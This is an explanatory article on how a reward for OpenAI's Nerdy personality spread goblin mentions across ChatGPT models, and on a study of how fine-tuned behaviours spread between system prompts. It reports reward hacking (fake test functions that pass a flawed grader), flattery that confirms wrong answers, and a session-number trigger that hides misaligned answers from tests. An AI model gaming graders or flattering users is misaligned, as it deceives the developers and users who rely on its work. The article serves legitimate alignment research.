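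OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning, with a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher on the Nerdy reward. Because the answers compared were to the same task, the result can't come from some tasks producing both more of these words and higher scores. The percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much the words raised the scores.

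### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading, it tracked mentions during training with and without that prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

An invented example shows how this fits with goblins being concentrated under Nerdy. Suppose training triples the share of answers that mention a goblin, from 4% to 12% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.05% to 0.15% without it. Nerdy answers are still 80 times as likely as the others to mention a goblin, but goblins also appear three times as often for users without the prompt.

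A fixed bonus for the word "goblin", like those Hewitt and colleagues gave to certain tokens, would have a similar effect. Adding 1.1 to a rare word's score roughly triples its probability under any prompt, since e^1.1 is about 3. The Nerdy training may therefore have changed something that the model uses under all prompts, although OpenAI did not test this explanation.

OpenAI concludes that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. It did not report a comparison model trained without the Nerdy reward, so another part of training could have raised both rates. The audit of the rewards makes that less likely because it found a specific incentive to write about goblins.

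Reusing the model's answers probably strengthened the habit. OpenAI used some of the answers its models wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for later supervised fine-tuning. Some of these answers mentioned goblins, so the next model learned to imitate them and wrote more goblins into the answers for the following round. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

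Reusing examples in supervised training can spread a habit more directly than reinforcement learning under one prompt. If an example mentions goblins but the Nerdy prompt has been removed, training on it directly teaches the model to mention goblins without that prompt. OpenAI does not report how many of the reused examples had the prompt removed, or how much of the spread came from reuse.

*RL's Razor* found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but that offers little protection against a tic like this one. The models could already write goblin metaphors, so the reward only had to make them more frequent.

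### The fixes and an outside test

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The Nerdy prompt had accounted for two-thirds of the goblin mentions, so removing it would have lowered the count even if the model's underlying tendency to mention creatures hadn't weakened. For future training, OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing creature words.

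These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added a line to the model's instructions in Codex that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the line. The added instruction doesn't change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command for users who want the goblin mentions back.

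Before OpenAI explained the cause, the LessWrong forum post *goblin mode 24 hours later* tried to reproduce the models' habit of mentioning goblins with short prompts. Asked ten times what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. The post took this as evidence against a training artefact and suggested that coding personas may sometimes have caused the habit.

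Ten answers are too few to rule out a rare habit. If 1% of answers contained a goblin, ten answers would contain none about 90% of the time. Several of the other prompts asked for a single word, which leaves no room for a metaphor. The same post quotes Arena, a site where people compare AI models, as saying that it saw the phenomenon in its own traffic, which had no instruction against mentioning creatures.

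### A laboratory version with 15 system prompts

OpenAI's case involves one company's models and many overlapping stages of training, so it can't show why a habit sometimes appears only with the prompt it was trained on and sometimes spreads to others. Jiachen Zhao and three colleagues studied this under controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026), using models small enough to train many times.

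They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without other instructions, and that this persona still influences its behaviour when a prompt asks for a different one. If the training prompt leaves the model close to its default persona, fine-tuning changes what the personas share, and the new behaviour spreads. If the prompt brings out a very different persona, fine-tuning mostly changes something specific to that prompt.

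A preliminary experiment illustrates the idea of a shared default. The team trained Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests. When they added a system prompt with instructions to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none.

For the main experiment, they taught four behaviours by supervised fine-tuning:

- mentioning goblins in answers to everyday requests, such as a question about the time in Perth
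- using short reasoning in mathematics
- flattery, which they trained by praising users' correct answers and measured by how often the model confirmed wrong ones
- reward hacking, which means exploiting the way an answer is scored instead of doing the task, for instance by writing code that recognises the visible test cases and fails on others

They trained each behaviour under 15 system prompts in two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, producing 120 tuned models. They trained each one for one epoch with LoRA, so the study did not involve deliberate overfitting.

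To measure how closely a behaviour stayed with its training prompt, Zhao and colleagues defined a narrowness score:

$$\Delta = B_{\text{training}}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}B_i$$

B_training is how often the model shows the behaviour under its training prompt, and B_i is how often it does so under each of n other prompts. The average leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 60% of its answers under the training prompt, and in 10%, 4% and 1% under three others. The other rates average 5%, so the score is 55 percentage points. If the other rates were 50%, 45% and 40%, the score would be 15 percentage points.

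A low score indicates broad spread only if the model has learned the behaviour well. A model that mentions goblins in 3% of answers under its training prompt and 2% elsewhere scores 1, but it has hardly learned the behaviour.

### Distance from the default assistant

The team then checked whether they could predict narrowness before any fine-tuning. They gave each original model 10,000 passages of web text under each system prompt, recorded its internal activity at the last token of the input, and averaged the results into one vector per prompt. They did the same without a system prompt to obtain the vector μ₀ for the default persona. The distance between a prompt's vector μ and the default is:

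$$d = 1-\frac{\mu\cdot\mu_0}{\lVert\mu\rVert\,\lVert\mu_0\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The team averaged it over a band of middle layers.

Behaviours were more confined to their training prompt when that prompt was further from the default. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, which corresponds to roughly half and a third of the variation in narrowness. (The paper's abstract uses "similarity" where its results show distance.) Distance can therefore help a developer rank training prompts, but, as the team acknowledges, it can't predict how far a particular behaviour will spread.

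One of the 15 prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's own Nerdy prompt. After goblin training under it, the narrowness score was 61.9, so goblin mentions were mostly confined to that prompt. This can be consistent with what happened in ChatGPT because the two results use different measures. OpenAI reported relative increases, while the narrowness score subtracts one rate from another. With the invented rates of 12% and 0.15%, ChatGPT would score 11.85, close to the maximum of 12 for a habit that appears in 12% of answers.

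In another of the team's experiments, with results averaged over three training prompts, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under other prompts. The ratio was about 160, compared with 78 in ChatGPT. A habit that counts as narrow in the laboratory can therefore still be frequent enough for users of a large product to notice.

### Training that moves a prompt towards the default

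Prompts differ in many ways besides distance, so a correlation across them can't show that distance controls the spread. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which they trained a model on one behaviour without a system prompt, then trained it further under a specific prompt. In every combination they tried, the earlier training made the later behaviour spread more widely.

The table shows how often the behaviour appeared under prompts other than the specific one, when both stages taught the same behaviour.

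| Behaviour | Training without a prompt only | Training under a specific prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblin mentions | 46.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% |
| Confirming wrong answers | 52.3% | 46.1% | 70.8% |
| Reward hacking | 64.5% | 27.0% | 71.0% |

As expected, much of the final spread was already there after the first stage. The goblin row is more informative, because the effect of training under a specific prompt depended on what came before it. When this was the only training, the goblin rate outside that prompt was 0.4%. When it followed training without a prompt, it raised the rate outside that prompt by more than 21 percentage points. This resembles OpenAI's feedback loop, where a habit already in the model's general behaviour could grow with each further round.

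The spread also increased when the two stages taught different behaviours. For example, goblin training without a prompt reduced the narrowness of later flattery training from 20.7 to 7.4. It also moved the later prompts closer to the default, as the hypothesis predicts.

In a more direct test, the first stage taught no new behaviour. The team used 8,000 passages of web text to train the model to respond under the nerdy mentor prompt as it would with no system prompt. They then taught it each behaviour under the nerdy prompt. For comparison, they also trained the model to respond under the nerdy prompt as it would under other personas, such as an angel. As a control, they trained it to respond under one persona as it would under another, with neither related to the nerdy mentor.

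| First stage | Distance of nerdy prompt from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: flattery | Narrowness: reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Nerdy prompt matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Nerdy prompt matched to angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Two unrelated personas matched | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Moving the nerdy prompt close to the default made reward hacking spread completely and flattery almost completely. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the team changed the distance deliberately and kept the later training the same. The smaller differences call for caution, since the control hardly changed the distance but still lowered the flattery score by 9 points and raised the reward-hacking score by 7.5.

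Distance also explains only part of the result, since it fell by 94% in the second row and goblins still remained fairly narrow. An odd word that appears in every training answer may be easier to tie to a prompt than a general tendency such as flattery, though the team did not investigate the difference.

In a further experiment, the team tried to locate the learned behaviour inside the tuned models by replacing part of a tuned model's internal activity with that of the original model and measuring how much of the behaviour disappeared. The replacement removed more of a narrow behaviour when made at the system prompt, and more of a broad one when made at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Those tokens are the same under every system prompt, so a change there could plausibly affect all personas.

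### A simpler explanation based on fixed wording

A model might also tie a behaviour to its training prompt just because the same words come before every example. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization. In one experiment, they trained a model to answer in French and in a playful tone, with an irrelevant statement before each request. When they tested it without that statement, one or both traits were weaker or absent. The traits generally spread more when training used thousands of different wordings of a prompt instead of one.

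On this view, a strange persona produces narrow behaviour because it is a distinctive cue, and its distance from the default may partly measure that distinctiveness. The vectors reflect all of a prompt's effects on the model's activity, not just the persona it brings out. One of the 15 prompts was a string of random characters, which describes no persona.

Some of Riché and Warncke's results are hard to explain by persona alone. They trained a model on insecure code and tested it with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The model was clearly less misaligned when they had trained it with Qwen's standard system prompt than when they had trained it with the helpful-assistant prompt. Both prompts describe an ordinary assistant, so their personas should be very similar. However, the researchers used one random seed for each result, and irrelevant prompts did not always suppress a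 trait. When they taught a model to write in Spanish and in capital letters, such prompts made the traits spread more.

An additional experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports the persona explanation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice with one of four fixed system prompts, and measured misaligned answers to general questions. If fixed wording were enough to confine the behaviour, all four prompts should have worked about equally well. The prompt describing a homunculus, an artificial being from alchemy, gave the narrowest result, with a narrowness score of 39.3, compared with 20.5 for a date, 11.4 for a random code and 8.2 for a session number. Only the homunculus prompt described a persona, so this evidence is limited.

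*Story Imprinting* (2026) finds that assistants pick up traits from human characters in their training stories when the assistants resemble those characters. The effect appeared in Kimi-K2.6 and, more weakly, in GPT-4.1. This fits the idea that closeness to the assistant's own persona matters, but it concerns characters in stories rather than system prompts.

One could compare the two explanations directly by training a model on thousands of rewordings of one persona's prompt. The behaviour should stay narrow if the persona is what limits it, but spread if the limit depends on fixed wording. Riché and Warncke varied the wording of prompts that asked for a trait, but not the wording of prompts for unrelated personas such as a nerdy mentor.

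The same test would be useful for deliberately overfitted characters. In Character-LLM, each further epoch might tie the persona more firmly to the instruction to play the character. In Riché and Warncke's French experiment, the suppression from irrelevant prompts grew with the size of the dataset, but the Spanish one showed no clear trend. Neither team reports the effect of more epochs. Character-LLM started from LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model with no established assistant persona, so the idea of distance from a default may not apply to it.

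### A penalty that protects the default persona

If behaviour spreads by changing the default persona, holding that persona still should contain it. Zhao and colleagues do this with persona-preserving regularisation, which adds a KL-divergence penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}+\text{KL}\left(p_{\text{original}}\,\|\,p_{\text{tuned}}\right)_{\text{no system prompt}}$$

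The task loss applies under the training prompt, while the penalty compares the original and tuned models only when there is no system prompt. The penalty therefore doesn't directly penalise a model for learning to mention goblins under "Nerdy", but it does penalise the model for mentioning them more often by default. The KL penalty that Kaczér and colleagues tested also weakened the medical persona they were training. Applying the penalty under a different prompt from the task loss is meant to avoid this.

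The team tested the penalty with "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt. Behaviour trained under this prompt normally spreads to other prompts because it is so close to the default. In Qwen3-4B, the penalty reduced the share of answers with goblins under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the share under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. Containment was less complete for reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B, where the rate under other prompts fell from 87.1% to 24.5%.

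Mixing in the original model's own answers, written without a system prompt, worked about as well. This method, called replay, may be more convenient because it needs no change to the loss.

The penalty works equally well for a behaviour that someone wants to hide. With the session number as a trigger and no penalty, the financial-advice model gave misaligned answers 57.1% of the time when the number was present and 48.8% when it was absent. With the penalty, the rates were 68.8% and 3.3%. A test that did not include the number would then miss most of the misaligned behaviour.

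### Less reward hacking in reinforcement learning

The penalty's most striking result comes from reinforcement learning. The team trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberately flawed grader. The model could define its own test function, and the grader accepted any solution if that function ran without an error, even if the function tested nothing. Cheating earned the same maximum reward as solving the problem properly.

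For this experiment, the penalty takes the two models in the opposite order:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}}+w\,\text{KL}\left(p_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,p_{\text{original}}\right)_{\text{no system prompt}}$$

The weight w was 0.05. The order of the two models in the divergence matters when the tuned model starts doing something that the original almost never did. Suppose the probability of beginning a fake test rises from 0.001 to 0.1, and treat everything else the model might write as one alternative. The divergence used in supervised fine-tuning is then about 0.10 and the reversed one is about 0.37, so the reversed penalty discourages a newly discovered trick more strongly.

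The researchers compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, a standard KL penalty under the training prompt, and inoculation prompting, in which they openly asked for the trick in the training prompt. They tested each model under four system prompts, one of which forbade reward hacking. The accuracies below are averages over the four prompts.

| Method | Average accuracy | Reward hacking, lowest to highest |
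|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 41.8% to 54.7% |
| Standard KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 23.3% to 45.1% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 0% to 0.2% |

Without a penalty, the model cheated in 53.6% of its answers even when told not to. The persona-preserving penalty almost eliminated cheating and kept the gain in accuracy. The drop in cheating is far too large to be due to chance, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because it amounts to about seven of the 150 test problems and the results varied by several points between the three runs.

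The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the other methods. The team tried the new penalty at weights from 0.01 to 1 but reports the standard penalty only at 0.05, and a smaller weight for the standard penalty might have preserved more of the accuracy. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) had tested inoculation prompting only in supervised fine-tuning and left open whether it would work in reinforcement learning.

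Cheating also disappeared under the training prompt, where the penalty does not apply. In supervised fine-tuning, the trained behaviour had remained strong under that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the results differ because every supervised example demonstrates the behaviour, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to produce it by chance before a reward can reinforce it. The penalty makes cheating rarer under every prompt, so the model is less likely to produce it that first time.

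Using the penalty when training a personality such as Nerdy might keep its playful style out of ordinary conversations, but it might also prevent the model from learning the style at all. The models already used goblin metaphors, so these would probably be harder to suppress than a trick the model had not yet discovered. The team tested goblins only with supervised fine-tuning, and its reinforcement-learning experiment rewarded code rather than style.
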